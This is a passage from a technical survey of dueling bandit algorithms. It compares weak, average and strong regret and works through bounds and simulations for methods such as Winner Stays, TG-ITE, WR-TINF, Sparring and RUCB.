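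At this worst gap, weak regret has no advantage over average and strong regret. The limit of ΔT applies to all three, since no arm is more than Δ behind. All three are therefore at most √(KT), and the lower bound shows that weak regret can be of that order. The learner spends most of the million rounds working out which arm is best, which leaves little time to test other arms without adding weak regret. Over a hundred million rounds with the same gaps, the advantage would return, because the bound on weak regret would stay at about 3,200, ignoring constants, while average regret would keep growing.

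Near-ties are worse under binary regret, where the conversion in the previous section turns K/Δ into K/Δ². Wang and Ding note that this order is unavoidable in the worst case. With ten arms and a gap of 0.0032, K/Δ² is about the whole million rounds, ignoring constants.

Near-ties between two losing arms hurt some algorithms but not all. Wang and Ding prove that the weak regret of their own method, TG-ITE, can become arbitrarily large as two losing arms approach a tie, even if the winner is well ahead of both. The method compares the two until one is clearly better, which may take a very long time and gives no information about the winner. Given a lower bound on the winner's smallest gap, it can cut these comparisons short. The regret bound for WR-TINF depends only on the gaps to the winner, so the problem comes from how TG-ITE runs its tests.

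### Whether knowing the horizon removes the difference

Bengs and colleagues remark that the three kinds of regret don't lead to fundamentally different problems when the number of rounds is known. This is right for algorithms that require an error of about 1/T before they replace a bad incumbent.

The Interleaved Filter of Yue and colleagues is one of these. It duels its incumbent against each remaining rival in turn. The simpler of its two versions eliminates a rival, or makes it the new incumbent, only when the confidence interval for the incumbent's probability of beating that rival excludes one half. It sets the error probability of each interval to 1/(TK²). When only one arm is left, it duels that arm against itself for the remaining rounds.

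Suppose this version starts with a losing arm in the five-arm example, which happens four times in five, and that the losing arms are tied with one another. The winner takes over after about ln(TK²)/0.2² duels against the incumbent, which is about 311 for ten thousand rounds and 426 for a million. Until then, three of every four duels don't include the winner. Once the winner is the incumbent, the algorithm still has to eliminate the other three arms, but these duels add only to average and strong regret. The totals are roughly as follows:

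| Rounds T | Weak regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 186 | 311 |
| 1,000,000 | 256 | 426 |

Both rise by 37% between the two rows. Weak regret grows with log T here because the algorithm keeps a bad incumbent until the evidence against it reaches a high confidence level, and a longer run raises that level.

As a claim about what any algorithm can achieve, though, the remark is wrong. A bound on weak regret that doesn't depend on T still holds when the learner knows T. The log T bound on average regret also remains, since knowing the length of the run provides no evidence about which arm is best. Wang and Ding use the same procedure for identifying the winner to obtain a strong regret bound that contains log T for a known horizon and a weak regret bound that is finite even over an unlimited run. With fixed gaps, the ratio of the best achievable average regret to the best achievable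 weak regret therefore grows without limit as T increases.

Weak regret can stop growing even if a learner mostly duels its incumbent against itself. If the learner tests the incumbent often enough that the chance of a wrong incumbent after t rounds falls like 1/t², the expected number of rounds with a wrong incumbent is finite, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The weak regret is then finite too. This testing takes about twice as many duels per rival as an error of 1/t would, so average regret still grows like log T. Chen and Frazier point out that existing bounds for strong regret carry over to weak regret only as bounds of order K log T. Such a bound may therefore greatly overstate the weak regret of an algorithm that spends most of its log T duels testing rivals against the winner.

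The remark also holds, for a different reason, when T is fixed and the gaps are the worst possible. In the equal-gap problems above, the worst case is of order √(KT) for all three kinds of regret. When the winner is well ahead, the difference is real but may be small in practice, since log T is only about 14 at a million rounds and the constants in two algorithms' bounds can easily differ by a larger factor.

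## Algorithms that keep one good arm and test another

An algorithm for weak regret has to get the best arm into the pair quickly and then keep it there while testing the other arms. Most algorithms in this section keep an incumbent and compare it with one challenger after another. They differ mainly in how much evidence they require before replacing the incumbent, which affects how fast regret grows with the number of arms and how much near-ties increase it.

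### Winner Stays

The weak-regret version of Winner Stays, which Chen and Frazier call WS-W, gives each arm a score equal to the duels it has won minus the duels it has lost. In each round it shows the two arms with the highest scores. It breaks ties in favour of arms shown in the previous round, and otherwise at random.

Here is a possible run with four arms, where A is the best:

| Duel | Pair | Winner | A | B | C | D |
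|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B, C | B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | B, D | D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | B, D | B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | B, D | B | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | B, A | A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | B, A | A | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | B, A | B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | B, A | A | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | B, A | A | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

After duel 2, D has the highest score, and A and B tie for second at 0. B stays under the tie-breaking rule because it was in the previous duel, so B and D keep dueling until one has a score of 2 and the other −1.

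Chen and Frazier call a series of duels between the same two arms an iteration. The example's three iterations end after duels 1, 4 and 9. With K arms, K − 1 iterations make up one pass through all the arms. (Chen and Frazier call this a round, but here a round is a single duel and T is the number of rounds.) An arm that loses an iteration doesn't appear again until the next pass. At the end of the first pass, the last winner has a score of K − 1 and every other arm has −1.

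The binary weak regret of this run is 4, because the first four duels don't include A. It stays at 4 as long as A remains the incumbent.

### Why a good incumbent becomes harder to dislodge

The second pass starts with A at 3 and the other arms at −1. If A wins its next duel with B, the scores are 4 and −2, and WS-W moves on to C or D. To take over, B must reach 4 while A falls to −2, which requires B to win five more duels than it loses.

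In general, the incumbent wins an iteration as soon as it is one duel ahead, while the challenger in iteration k of pass ℓ has to get K(ℓ − 1) + k duels ahead. Each iteration is a version of the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler repeatedly bets one dollar and stops when the money runs out or reaches a target. Here the incumbent is the gambler, starting with K(ℓ − 1) + k dollars and aiming for one dollar more.

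If A wins each duel with probability 0.8, the standard formula gives these chances of losing an iteration as the incumbent:

| Pass | Iteration | Lead the challenger needs | Chance that A loses its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.0003% |

A bad incumbent doesn't get the same protection. Suppose B is the incumbent, A is the challenger, and B wins 20% of their duels. B survives only if it gets one duel ahead at some point, which happens with probability at most 0.2/0.8, or 25%, however large B's score is. A therefore takes over at least 75% of the time.

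B's score does affect how long this takes. A gains an average of 0.6 duels on B per round, so it needs about 85 duels to build the lead of 51 that a challenger needs at the start of the second pass with 50 arms. Later passes take longer.

The total regret remains finite because long delays are increasingly unlikely. At the end of pass ℓ, every arm except the incumbent has a score of −ℓ. So if A is not the incumbent, its score has fallen to −ℓ, even though A wins most of its duels. The probability that this ever happens is at most (0.2/0.8)^ℓ, which is 25% after one pass, 6% after two and 1.6% after three. The number of duels needed to replace a bad incumbent grows only in proportion to ℓ, so the expected regret from later passes shrinks towards zero, as in the staged scheme of the previous section.

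### The bounds and how loose they are

Let p be the smallest probability with which the better of any two arms wins a duel. Chen and Frazier bound the expected binary weak regret of WS-W over an unlimited run by

2p³ / (2p − 1)⁶ × K(ln K + 1) + K / (2p − 1)²

if the arms have a total order, and by

pK² / (2p − 1)³ + K / (2p − 1)²

if there is only a Condorcet winner. (Their summary of the total-order result gives a fifth power of 2p − 1, but the theorem has a sixth.)

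The extra factor of K in the second bound comes from how many times a bad incumbent must be replaced. In a total order, each correct replacement moves up the order. If 50 arms arrive in random order and no duel is noisy, the best arm so far changes only three or four times. Without a total order, the new incumbent may lose to many of the arms still to come, so a single pass can include many slow replacements.

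For 50 arms and p = 0.8, the total-order bound is about 5,530 and the Condorcet bound is about 9,400. At p = 0.7, the total-order bound is higher, at about 41,400 compared with 27,700, because its sixth power grows so quickly. Both bounds hold for ordered arms, so the lower one applies.

Chen and Frazier simulated the 50-arm problem with the better arm in each pair having an 80% chance of winning a duel. WS-W found the best arm after about 500 comparisons, so its binary weak regret by then was at most about 500, less than a tenth of the bound. The bound is higher partly because the proof allows for about 29 iterations with an incumbent worse than its challenger, while a noiseless run would need only three or four. The weak regret of RUCB, an algorithm designed for strong regret, grew roughly linearly over the period they plotted.

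The bounds also exaggerate the effect of near-ties. They become infinite when two losing arms are exactly tied, since p is then one half, but WS-W still finishes an iteration between tied arms in a finite number of duels on average. By the gambler's ruin formula, that average equals the lead the challenger needs, which is 51 at the start of the second pass with 50 arms.

In the Yelp experiment, with 100 restaurants and 49 users, Chen and Frazier modelled each user's tastes as a linear function of 20 numbers computed from each restaurant's reviews. They used the model's errors to set the noise in the simulated choices. They ran the algorithms separately for each user and averaged the results, measuring weak regret in utilities. WS-W had lower regret than RUCB and an active-ranking method called QSA, and found the best restaurant after about 500 duels.

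This shows that WS-W can work when preferences are less regular than a constant 80% win rate, although the choices were simulated. But a delivery app that learned about each customer from scratch would need more than a year to collect 500 choices from someone who ordered every day. Weak regret would be small sooner if WS-W had already found restaurants nearly as good as the favourite, but the app would probably also need to learn from other customers.

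### Longer matches instead of running scores

Peköz, Ross and Zhang (2020), in *Dueling Bandit Problems*, study the case where the best arm wins each duel with probability at least p, and the learner doesn't know p. They propose a policy called Beat the Winner and bound the expected number of rounds it plays without the best arm over an infinite run. The policy keeps the challengers in a queue. As Kolpaczki and colleagues describe it, the incumbent plays a match against the first arm in the queue until one of them has a set number of wins. The loser goes to the back of the queue, and the next match requires one more win.

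Both arms start each match at zero, so the incumbent carries no lead over from earlier matches. A good incumbent becomes safer as matches get longer because chance is less likely to decide the result. An arm that wins 80% of its duels loses a first-to-one match 20% of the time, a first-to-five match about 2% of the time and a first-to-ten match about 0.16% of the time.

The drawback is that matches keep getting longer even before the best arm has played. Suppose there are 100 arms and the best one enters after 50 matches. Those matches take at least 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 duels, all without the best arm. With twice as many arms and the best one again halfway down the queue, the minimum is about 5,000. Regret must therefore grow at least like K². Saad, Carpentier and colleagues give the bound as K² + K/m⁴, where m is again the winner's smallest gap. Kolpaczki and colleagues quote a bound that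 is close to K/m⁴ for small gaps and has no K² term, which can't be right for large K if the matches lengthen as they describe.

Kolpaczki and colleagues' own version, Beat the Winner Reset, returns to the shortest match length whenever the incumbent loses. Even the shortest match is long enough to be fairly reliable. If the best arm's smallest gap is 0.1, the first match requires 67 wins. Once the best arm is the incumbent, the chance that it ever loses its place is at most 1/e, or about 37%. They prove a binary weak regret bound of 20K ln K / m², which doesn't depend on the gaps between losing arms.

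Beat the Winner Reset has to know m to set the match lengths, whereas WS-W doesn't need to know any gap. Despite the better growth rate, its bound for 50 arms with every gap equal to 0.3 is about 43,500, nearly eight times the total-order bound for WS-W. If all gaps are equal, the bound for Beat the Winner Reset is lower than WS-W's only when they are below about 0.04.

Resetting is more clearly useful when preferences change, since a long-standing incumbent may no longer be the best. Kolpaczki and colleagues simulated 500 random problems for each of several such settings. The regret of the original Beat the Winner jumped by more at each change, because its matches kept getting longer. The reset version avoided these growing jumps.

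### Drawing the second arm from a flatter distribution

WR-TINF, from Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, gives each arm a probability of being chosen and moves probability towards arms that do well, rather than keeping a fixed incumbent. It builds on a method for average regret that treats the two places in the pair as two ordinary learners, each choosing one arm. Unchanged, that method would make both places converge on the same arm, so WR-TINF draws the second arm differently.

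In each round, WR-TINF first draws two trial arms from its current distribution without showing them. If they differ, the distribution is assumed to still provide enough exploration, and WR-TINF draws the pair to show from it. If they are the same, it draws only the first arm to show from that distribution. For the second, it raises the probabilities to the power 2/3 and rescales them to sum to one, which makes rarely chosen arms more likely.

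Suppose the current probabilities are 0.97 for A and 0.01 each for B, C and D. The two trial arms are the same about 94% of the time. In those rounds, the flatter distribution gives A a probability of about 0.876 and each other arm about 0.041, so the second arm differs from A about 12% of the time instead of 3%.

This exploration doesn't weaken the guarantee on weak regret. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues show this by comparing the pair shown to the user with the trial pair, which the user never sees. When the trial arms differ, the shown pair has the same distribution as two independent draws, and its weak regret is at most its average regret. When the trial arms are the same, the first shown arm is as good on average as the trial arm, and a bad second arm can't raise the weak regret above the first arm's regret. In both cases, the expected weak regret of the shown pair is at most the average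 regret of the trial pairs.

The flatter distribution also makes the learner's estimates more stable. WR-TINF updates its estimates from the second arm's results, dividing each result by the probability of drawing that arm. This corrects for testing some arms less often, but it gives each result for a rarely drawn arm a large weight. In the example, a result for B is multiplied by about 24 when B has a probability of 0.041, but it would be multiplied by 100 at 0.01.

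With these better estimates, the weak regret is at most a constant times

√(K/m) × √(sum of 1/g(i) over all losing arms)

where g(i) is arm i's gap to the winner. This is never more than K/m, which matches the order of the lower bound in the previous section. It can be much less when only a few rivals are close. With ten arms, one of them 0.01 behind the winner and the other eight 0.25 behind, the expression is about 360, compared with 1,000 for K/m. The algorithm needs neither the gaps nor the length of the run.

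WR-TINF still duels A against itself in about 85% of rounds in the example above, which adds no weak regret if A is the winner. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues note that ruling out self-duels wouldn't improve their guarantee significantly. The self-duels explain why WR-TINF did well in their 150-arm simulation when measured by average regret.

### Looking for each arm's strongest opponent

Saad, Carpentier and colleagues designed their other algorithm, WR-EXP3-IX, for the case in the previous section where losing arms beat one another by wider margins than the winner beats them. It eliminates losing arms using duels between them.

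WR-EXP3-IX tests the arms in turn. While arm i is under test, it takes part in every duel, and an ordinary bandit algorithm called EXP3-IX tries to choose the opponent that beats it most often. Arm i's score rises by one half after each win and falls by one half after each loss. Once the score after n duels reaches −B√n, WR-EXP3-IX moves to the next arm. B starts at 1 and doubles after each pass through all the arms.

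Suppose some opponent beats i by a gap of 0.4. Once EXP3-IX has found that opponent, i's score falls by about 0.4 per duel and reaches the limit in six or seven duels when B = 1. If the only opponent available were a winner with a gap of 0.01, reaching the limit would take about 10,000 duels. These figures ignore noise and the duels needed to find the strong opponent.

When the winner is under test, its score tends to rise against any opponent. The score may still reach the limit by chance, but the bound on that probability contains a factor of exp(−B²), which is about 0.37 for B = 1, 0.02 for B = 2 and one in nine million for B = 4. Eventually the winner begins a test that never ends, and every duel from then on has zero weak regret because it includes the winner.

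Let h(i) be the largest gap by which any arm beats i. Apart from a very slowly growing factor, the weak regret is at most of order

K log(K/m) × (sum of g(i)/h(i)² over all losing arms)

The quadratic growth in K comes from searching through the possible opponents of every arm. To see when the search is worthwhile, suppose the winner has the same gap g over every rival, and every rival has some opponent that beats it by h. Ignoring logarithms, WR-EXP3-IX has the better bound when h is more than √K times g. With 100 arms, h must be more than ten times g, and since no gap can be larger than one half, g must be below 0.05. With 10,000 arms, g must be below 0.005. The search therefore helps only in problems where the winner barely beats arms that other arms beat easily.

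The simulations in the paper give a different picture. Each result is the average of 20 runs:

| Arms | Rounds | Preferences | Result for weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | Total order, better arm wins 80% | WS-W and WR-EXP3-IX do better than WR-TINF |
| 150 | 100,000 | Winner wins 90%, no order among the rest | WR-EXP3-IX still has an advantage, WR-TINF closes some of the gap |
| 400 | 50,000 | Same pattern as with 150 arms | WR-TINF does better than both |

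In all three cases, the winner beats each rival by as much as any other arm does, so by the rule above WR-TINF should have the advantage, but it does only with 400 arms. With 30 or 150, constants that the bounds leave out seem to matter more than the difference between K and K². None of the simulations tests the case WR-EXP3-IX is meant for, where the winner's margins are narrow and the gaps among the other arms are large.

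In the 400-arm simulation, Saad, Carpentier and colleagues also observed a few runs in which WS-W had very high regret because the winner lost its first iterations and had to wait a long time for another chance. The gambler's ruin formula gives a rough estimate of the wait. When the winner first appears as a challenger, it loses the iteration about one time in nine, even though it wins 90% of duels. In the second pass, a challenger needs a lead of more than 400 to replace the incumbent. About 200 other challengers come before the winner on average, and roughly half of them are better than the incumbent they meet. Replacing that many incumbents takes about 50,000 duels, which is the length of the whole run.

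### Identifying an incumbent first, then screening challengers

TG-ITE, by Wang and Ding, keeps the incumbent and challenger of WS-W but makes mistakes easier to correct. It first identifies a likely winner to serve as the incumbent, then repeatedly tests that arm against all the others.

Each test compares two arms until the observed win rate is far enough from one half for a chosen error probability. With eight arms, TG-ITE might start with A as champion and divide the others into blocks of one, two and four: {B}, {C, D} and {E, F, G, H}. It holds a knockout tournament within each block, and the winner then meets the current champion, which takes seven tests in total. If F is the best arm, it must win two tests in its block and one against the champion. The best arm takes part in exactly three tests wherever it starts. If those three are correct, it ends up as champion, even if every other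 test is wrong or the preferences among the other arms form cycles.

The block structure keeps the number of duels proportional to K. A simpler method would give every test an error probability of about 1/K, which lengthens each test by a factor of log K. TG-ITE allows a larger error probability in larger blocks, so only the few arms in the smallest blocks get the strictest tests. The largest block, which holds half of the arms, gets shorter tests.

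For weak regret, this first stage only needs to find the winner with probability at least 3/4. TG-ITE then screens the incumbent against every other arm. If no challenger appears to beat the incumbent, it keeps its place. Otherwise, the incumbent enters a knockout with the challengers that appeared to beat it, and the winner becomes the next incumbent. The error probabilities start at 1/64 and fall by a factor of four each time TG-ITE repeats the screening.

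If the incumbent is the best arm, screening adds no weak regret, and only a wrong test can lead to a high-regret knockout. Otherwise, the best arm is among the challengers, and the first screening makes it the incumbent with probability at least 31/32. In WS-W, the lead a challenger needs grows by K with every pass. In TG-ITE, each new screening multiplies the allowed error by 1/4, which lengthens a test by a fixed amount regardless of the number of arms. This is why total weak regret can grow like K instead of K².

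Let s be the smallest gap between any two arms. Wang and Ding bound the binary weak regret by a constant times K/s² × (log(1/s) + 1), provided no two arms are tied. They describe TG-ITE as the first winner-stays style algorithm with weak regret linear in K. The learner can also make the first stage more reliable, announce a winner with any chosen error probability δ, and then continue screening, which adds a term of order K/s² × log(1/δ) to the bound.

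TG-ITE can be slow on small problems despite its linear growth. With a gap of 0.3, its stopping rule typically requires about 70 duels per test. For 50 arms, the first stage has 49 tests, or about 3,500 duels, while WS-W found the best arm after about 500 duels in Chen and Frazier's simulation.

Wang and Ding simulated a larger problem, with 256 arms and 50,000 rounds, in which the winner's smallest gap was 0.26 and the other arms had no total order. Over 30 runs, TG-ITE had lower average weak regret than WS-W, WR-TINF and WR-EXP3-IX, and its results varied much less. A method based on WSW-PE, an extension of WS-W that Ma and colleagues published in 2025, had a lower average than TG-ITE but varied far more from run to run. The choice between these two depends on whether an occasional very bad run is acceptable.

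TG-ITE's main weakness, described in the previous section, is that it performs poorly when losing arms are nearly tied. Wang and Ding measured the effect by keeping the winner's gap at 0.30 and shrinking the gap between other arms. Each time they halved it, identification took about 4.6 times as many comparisons. TG-ITE had higher weak regret than WR-TINF once the smallest gap was 0.20 or less, and at 0.05 the first stage no longer finished within a million rounds. When they instead set the winner's gap to 0.05 and kept the others at 0.20, TG-ITE had about a tenth of WR-TINF's weak regret.

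If TG-ITE caps the length of its tests using a known lower bound b on the winner's smallest gap, its weak regret is at most of order K/b², even with exact ties between losing arms. Tests that involve the winner are still reliable, and the results of the other tests don't matter. Wang and Ding gave this version the true gap in their experiments, so the experiments don't show how well it works with a cautious guess.

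### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants. As above, m is the winner's smallest gap, s is the smallest gap between any two arms, g(i) is arm i's gap to the winner, and h(i) is the largest gap by which any arm beats i. All the bounds hold for runs of any length.

| Algorithm | Assumptions | Bound on weak regret | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS-W | Total order | K log K / s⁶ | Binary |
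| WS-W | Condorcet winner, no ties | K² / s³ | Binary |
| Beat the Winner | Condorcet winner | K² + K / m⁴ | Binary |
| Beat the Winner Reset | Condorcet winner, m known | K log K / m² | Binary |
| WR-TINF | Condorcet winner | K / m or less | Gap |
| WR-EXP3-IX | Condorcet winner | K log(K/m) × sum of g(i) / h(i)² | Gap |
| TG-ITE | Condorcet winner, no ties | K log(1/s) / s² | Binary |
| TG-ITE with capped tests | Condorcet winner, lower bound b on m known | K / b² | Binary |

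The last column matters when comparing rows. In binary loss, WR-TINF's K/m becomes K/m², which is of the same order as the K/b² of TG-ITE with capped tests if b equals m.

Suppose there are 100 arms, the winner beats each of the others by 0.1, and the closest two losing arms are 0.01 apart. Ignoring constants, the bounds in binary loss are about 10,000 for WR-TINF, 46,000 for Beat the Winner Reset, 1 million for Beat the Winner, 4.6 million for TG-ITE, and 10 billion for WS-W when only a Condorcet winner is assumed. If the closest losing arms were 0.1 apart, the bounds for TG-ITE and WS-W would fall to about 23,000 and 10 million, and the other three would stay the same.

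## Algorithms that bring both arms to the best

WS-W never pairs an arm with itself, so its average and strong regret grow in proportion to T however quickly it finds the best arm. An algorithm for average or strong regret has to pair the best arm with itself for most of the run. Some algorithms identify a likely best arm and pair it with itself for a block of rounds. Others choose the two arms by separate rules that both come to favour the best arm, and an arm duels itself whenever the two choices agree.

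### Self-duels in growing blocks

Chen and Frazier adapted WS-W to strong regret by following each pass through the arms with a block of rounds in which the winner of that pass duels itself. In this version, called WS-S, the block after pass ℓ lasts β^ℓ rounds, rounded down, where β is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. WS-W then continues from the scores it had before the block.

The blocks can grow because mistakes become rarer. If the better arm wins every duel with probability at least p, the chance that pass ℓ ends with the wrong arm is at most ((1 − p)/p)^ℓ. A block with the wrong arm adds up to β^ℓ to binary strong regret, so the expected loss from that block is at most

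(β × (1 − p)/p)^ℓ

The bound on a block's loss shrinks from one block to the next only if β is less than p/(1 − p), which is about 1.22 when p = 0.55. If β is 1.1, the bounds are 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total loss over all blocks is at most 9. If β is 1.5, the bound rises by 23% with each block, and the bound on the total grows roughly like √T instead of log T.

When β is too small, the algorithm explores for too long. The table is for 16 arms and a million rounds. Each pass needs at least 15 duels between different arms, and each of these duels adds 1 to binary strong regret.

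| β | Length of block 20 | Passes in the run | Exploratory duels, at least | Condition holds if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | about 930 | about 13,900 | 0.502 |
| 1.1 | 6 | about 120 | about 1,800 | 0.524 |
| 1.5 | 3,325 | about 32 | about 490 | 0.600 |

For arms with a total order, Chen and Frazier bound the binary strong regret by

2p³ / (2p − 1)⁶ × K(ln K + 1) + K / (2p − 1) × ln(T(β − 1)) / ln β

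The first term is part of the WS-W bound and doesn't depend on T. The second comes from the number of passes, which grows with log T because the blocks grow exponentially. With 16 arms, p = 0.8 and a million rounds, the bound is about 4,500 for β = 1.1 and 1,700 for β = 3. Chen and Frazier therefore suggest making β as large as the condition allows, but this requires knowing p.

WS-S with β = 1.1 had lower regret than all seven competing methods on the sushi preferences and on five search rankers from the MSLR dataset. This held for both binary strong regret and utility-based average regret. WS-S also did well in a four-arm problem where the three losing arms form a cycle, although another method had lower average regret after 100 rounds.

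WS-S worked on the sushi data with β = 1.1, although the theory doesn't guarantee that it would. In the preference matrix that Chen and Frazier print, one type of sushi beats another with probability only 0.512, so the condition would require β to be below about 1.05. WS-S probably worked anyway because the best sushi beats most of the others by much wider margins.

Chen and Frazier also varied β on the MSLR rankers. WS-S did better than two leading methods, RUCB and RMED, when β was 1.05, 1.1 or 1.2, but worse than both when β was 1.01 or 1.5. So β doesn't need fine tuning on that problem, but a designer who knows nothing about the gaps could easily choose a bad value.

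Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *Dueling Bandits*, avoid this choice with DoublerBAI, which divides the run into epochs. In each epoch, the left arm is the best arm from the previous epoch, and a best-arm identification procedure chooses the right arm. Once the procedure identifies a winner, that arm stays on the right until the epoch ends. If the procedure identifies the same arm in two consecutive epochs, that arm duels itself for the rest of the second epoch.

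The procedure's error probability in each epoch is one divided by the length of the next epoch, so the expected loss from carrying over a wrong arm stays bounded. The epochs have to grow very quickly, for example ending at rounds 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Each identification then takes about twice as many duels as the one before, and the total is proportional to log T. If the epochs only doubled in length, a run would contain about log T of them, each needing up to log T duels, for a total of order (log T)², which matches the bound for an earlier algorithm called Doubler.

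### Two learners that choose one arm each

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) proposed Sparring, a method that never commits to an arm. It runs two ordinary bandit learners, and each chooses one arm of the pair without seeing the other's choice. After the duel, the learner whose arm lost records a loss of 1 and the other records 0.

This works for average regret because of an exact identity. Write w for the Condorcet winner, and suppose the left learner chooses i and the right learner chooses j. The left learner's expected loss is q(j,i), the probability that j beats i. If it had chosen w against the same opponent, its expected loss would have been q(j,w). The regrets of the two learners are therefore

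- left: q(j,i) − q(j,w)
- right: q(i,j) − q(i,w)

Now add them. One of the two arms must win, so q(j,i) + q(i,j) = 1. By the definition of the gap to the winner, q(j,w) = ½ − g(j) and q(i,w) = ½ − g(i). The sum is

1 − (½ − g(j)) − (½ − g(i)) = g(i) + g(j)

Over a whole run, average regret is half the sum of the two learners' regrets, so any regret bound for an ordinary learner that holds in this setting also bounds average regret.

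In the three-arm matrix from the first section, B beats C with probability 0.67. If the left learner shows B and the right learner shows C, the left learner's expected loss is 0.33. It would have been 0.25 with A, so the left learner's regret is 0.08. The right learner's expected loss is 0.67, compared with 0.40 for A, so its regret is 0.27. Half the sum of the two regrets is 0.175, which equals the mean of B's gap (0.10) and C's gap (0.25) because the left learner's regret is 0.02 below B's gap and the right learner's is 0.02 above C's.

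Weak regret can't be split between two learners in this way. Suppose it were the sum of one term for the left arm and one for the right. The pairs (A,A), (A,D) and (D,A) all have zero weak regret, so replacing A with D on either side would add nothing. The pair (D,D) would then also have zero weak regret, but its weak regret is D's whole gap. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the mean is linear in the gaps and the minimum is not.

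Average regret is never less than weak regret, so the identity still gives a bound on weak regret. But two learners that minimise their own regrets will both settle on A, so WR-TINF draws its second arm differently.

The maximum of the two gaps doesn't split into a separate term for each arm either. Replacing A with D on one side of (A,A) adds D's gap, so adding the two sides separately would count that gap twice for (D,D) instead of once. But the sum of two gaps is never less than the larger one, so strong regret is at most the sum of the two learners' regrets.

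### Which learners can spar

Each learner faces an opponent that is also learning, so the win rates of its arms change over time. Suppose the left learner mostly tries B while the right learner is playing C, and B wins 67% of those duels. Later, after the right learner has settled on A, the left learner tries A and wins only half the time. A learner that assumes every arm has a fixed win rate would rank B above A.

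Learners built for adversarial problems don't make that assumption. They guarantee regret of order √(KT) even if an opponent sets the losses. Ailon and colleagues noted that Sparring inherits this guarantee but didn't work out the proof in their paper. Hilgendorf reports that they included Sparring mainly for its experimental results, which they said were better than those of their other two algorithms. For a long time, anyone using Sparring had to either accept a √T guarantee or make the much stronger assumption that preferences depend linearly on utilities.

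Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, obtained a log T bound assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists. Their algorithm, Versatile-DB, keeps the two learners but has both use an algorithm that Zimmert and Seldin had designed for problems that may or may not be adversarial.

Each learner in Versatile-DB estimates how much every arm would have lost so far, and chooses arms with larger estimated losses less often. Once the opponent mostly shows the winner, the estimated loss of an arm with gap g exceeds the winner's by about g per round. The learner then chooses that arm in round t with probability roughly 1/(g²t), ignoring constants. Showing the arm adds g to the loss, so the expected addition is about 1/(gt) in round t and about ln T / g over T rounds. With a gap of 0.2, the probability falls tenfold between rounds 1,000 and 10,000, and the winner fills both places in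 the pair more and more often.

The full bound on average regret is

(sum of (4 ln T + 12) / g(i) over all losing arms) + 4 ln T + 1/m + 1.5√K + 8

where m is the winner's smallest gap. The same algorithm also has a bound of 4√(KT) + 1 that holds even if the preferences change every round, with regret measured against the best single arm in hindsight. It doesn't need to know which kind of problem it faces.

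Saha and Gaillard compare this with a bound for RUCB of order K log T / m² + K². Their bound divides by the gap instead of its square and has no K² term. For the five-arm example with all gaps equal to 0.2, their bound on regret is still about 1,400 after a million rounds, while the leading term of the lower bound is 67. RMED, which Komiyama and colleagues proposed with their lower bound, matches that leading term as T grows, but Saha and Gaillard point out that its bound has large additional terms that matter in shorter runs.

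In simulations with ten arms, Versatile-DB generally had lower average regret than RUCB, RMED and two other algorithms. It again did best when Saha and Gaillard corrupted the feedback by flipping 20% or 40% of the outcomes at random. Random flips are a mild kind of corruption, though. Flipping 20% of outcomes shrinks every gap to 60% of its original size, which makes the best arm harder to find but doesn't change which arm is best.

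*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) extends the method to screens with more than two places. Versatile-DB picks two arms, and copies of them fill all the places. With four places, each arm appears twice. Under the paper's model of how people choose, one third of the possible pairings match an arm with its own copy, so a gap of 0.2 looks like 0.13. The bound on the mean gap of the arms shown has the same growth rate as for two arms. The extra places don't help the algorithm learn faster, because it still compares only two arms at a time.

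### How Relative UCB chooses its second arm

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound* introduced an algorithm, RUCB, that chooses the second arm in response to the first. For every pair of arms, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the probability that arm i beats arm j after n duels between them:

upper(i,j) = (i's share of the wins) + √(α ln t / n)

Here t is the current round and α is a setting above one half. An arm can be the champion if its upper estimate is at least one half against every other arm, and RUCB picks one such arm at random. The second arm is the one with the highest upper estimate against the champion. The champion's upper estimate against itself is always one half, so a self-duel happens only when every rival's upper estimate has fallen below one half. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* explains that RUCB uses optimistic estimates of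 the champion when choosing it and pessimistic ones when choosing its opponent, because a premature self-duel would waste a round.

The table shows what RUCB does in rounds where A is the champion. It covers one possible run on the three-arm matrix, with α = 0.6 and every observed win rate equal to its true value.

| Round | A–B duels so far | A–C duels so far | B's upper estimate against A | C's upper estimate against A | Pair |
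|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 25 | 0.624 | 0.582 | A, B |
| 300 | 210 | 55 | 0.528 | 0.499 | A, B |
| 1,000 | 420 | 70 | 0.499 | 0.493 | A, A |

By round 300, the algorithm has ruled out C as the champion and no longer needs to pair it with A. Ruling out B takes longer because its gap is smaller. By round 1,000, the algorithm pairs A with itself.

RUCB eventually interrupts the self-duels, because the upper estimates rise as ln t grows. Around round 1,100, B's upper estimate is back at one half and RUCB compares A with B again. These checks become rarer over time. After a million rounds, RUCB has compared A with B about 830 times and with C about 130 times, and nearly all the other rounds were self-duels.

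### How Double Thompson Sampling chooses its second arm

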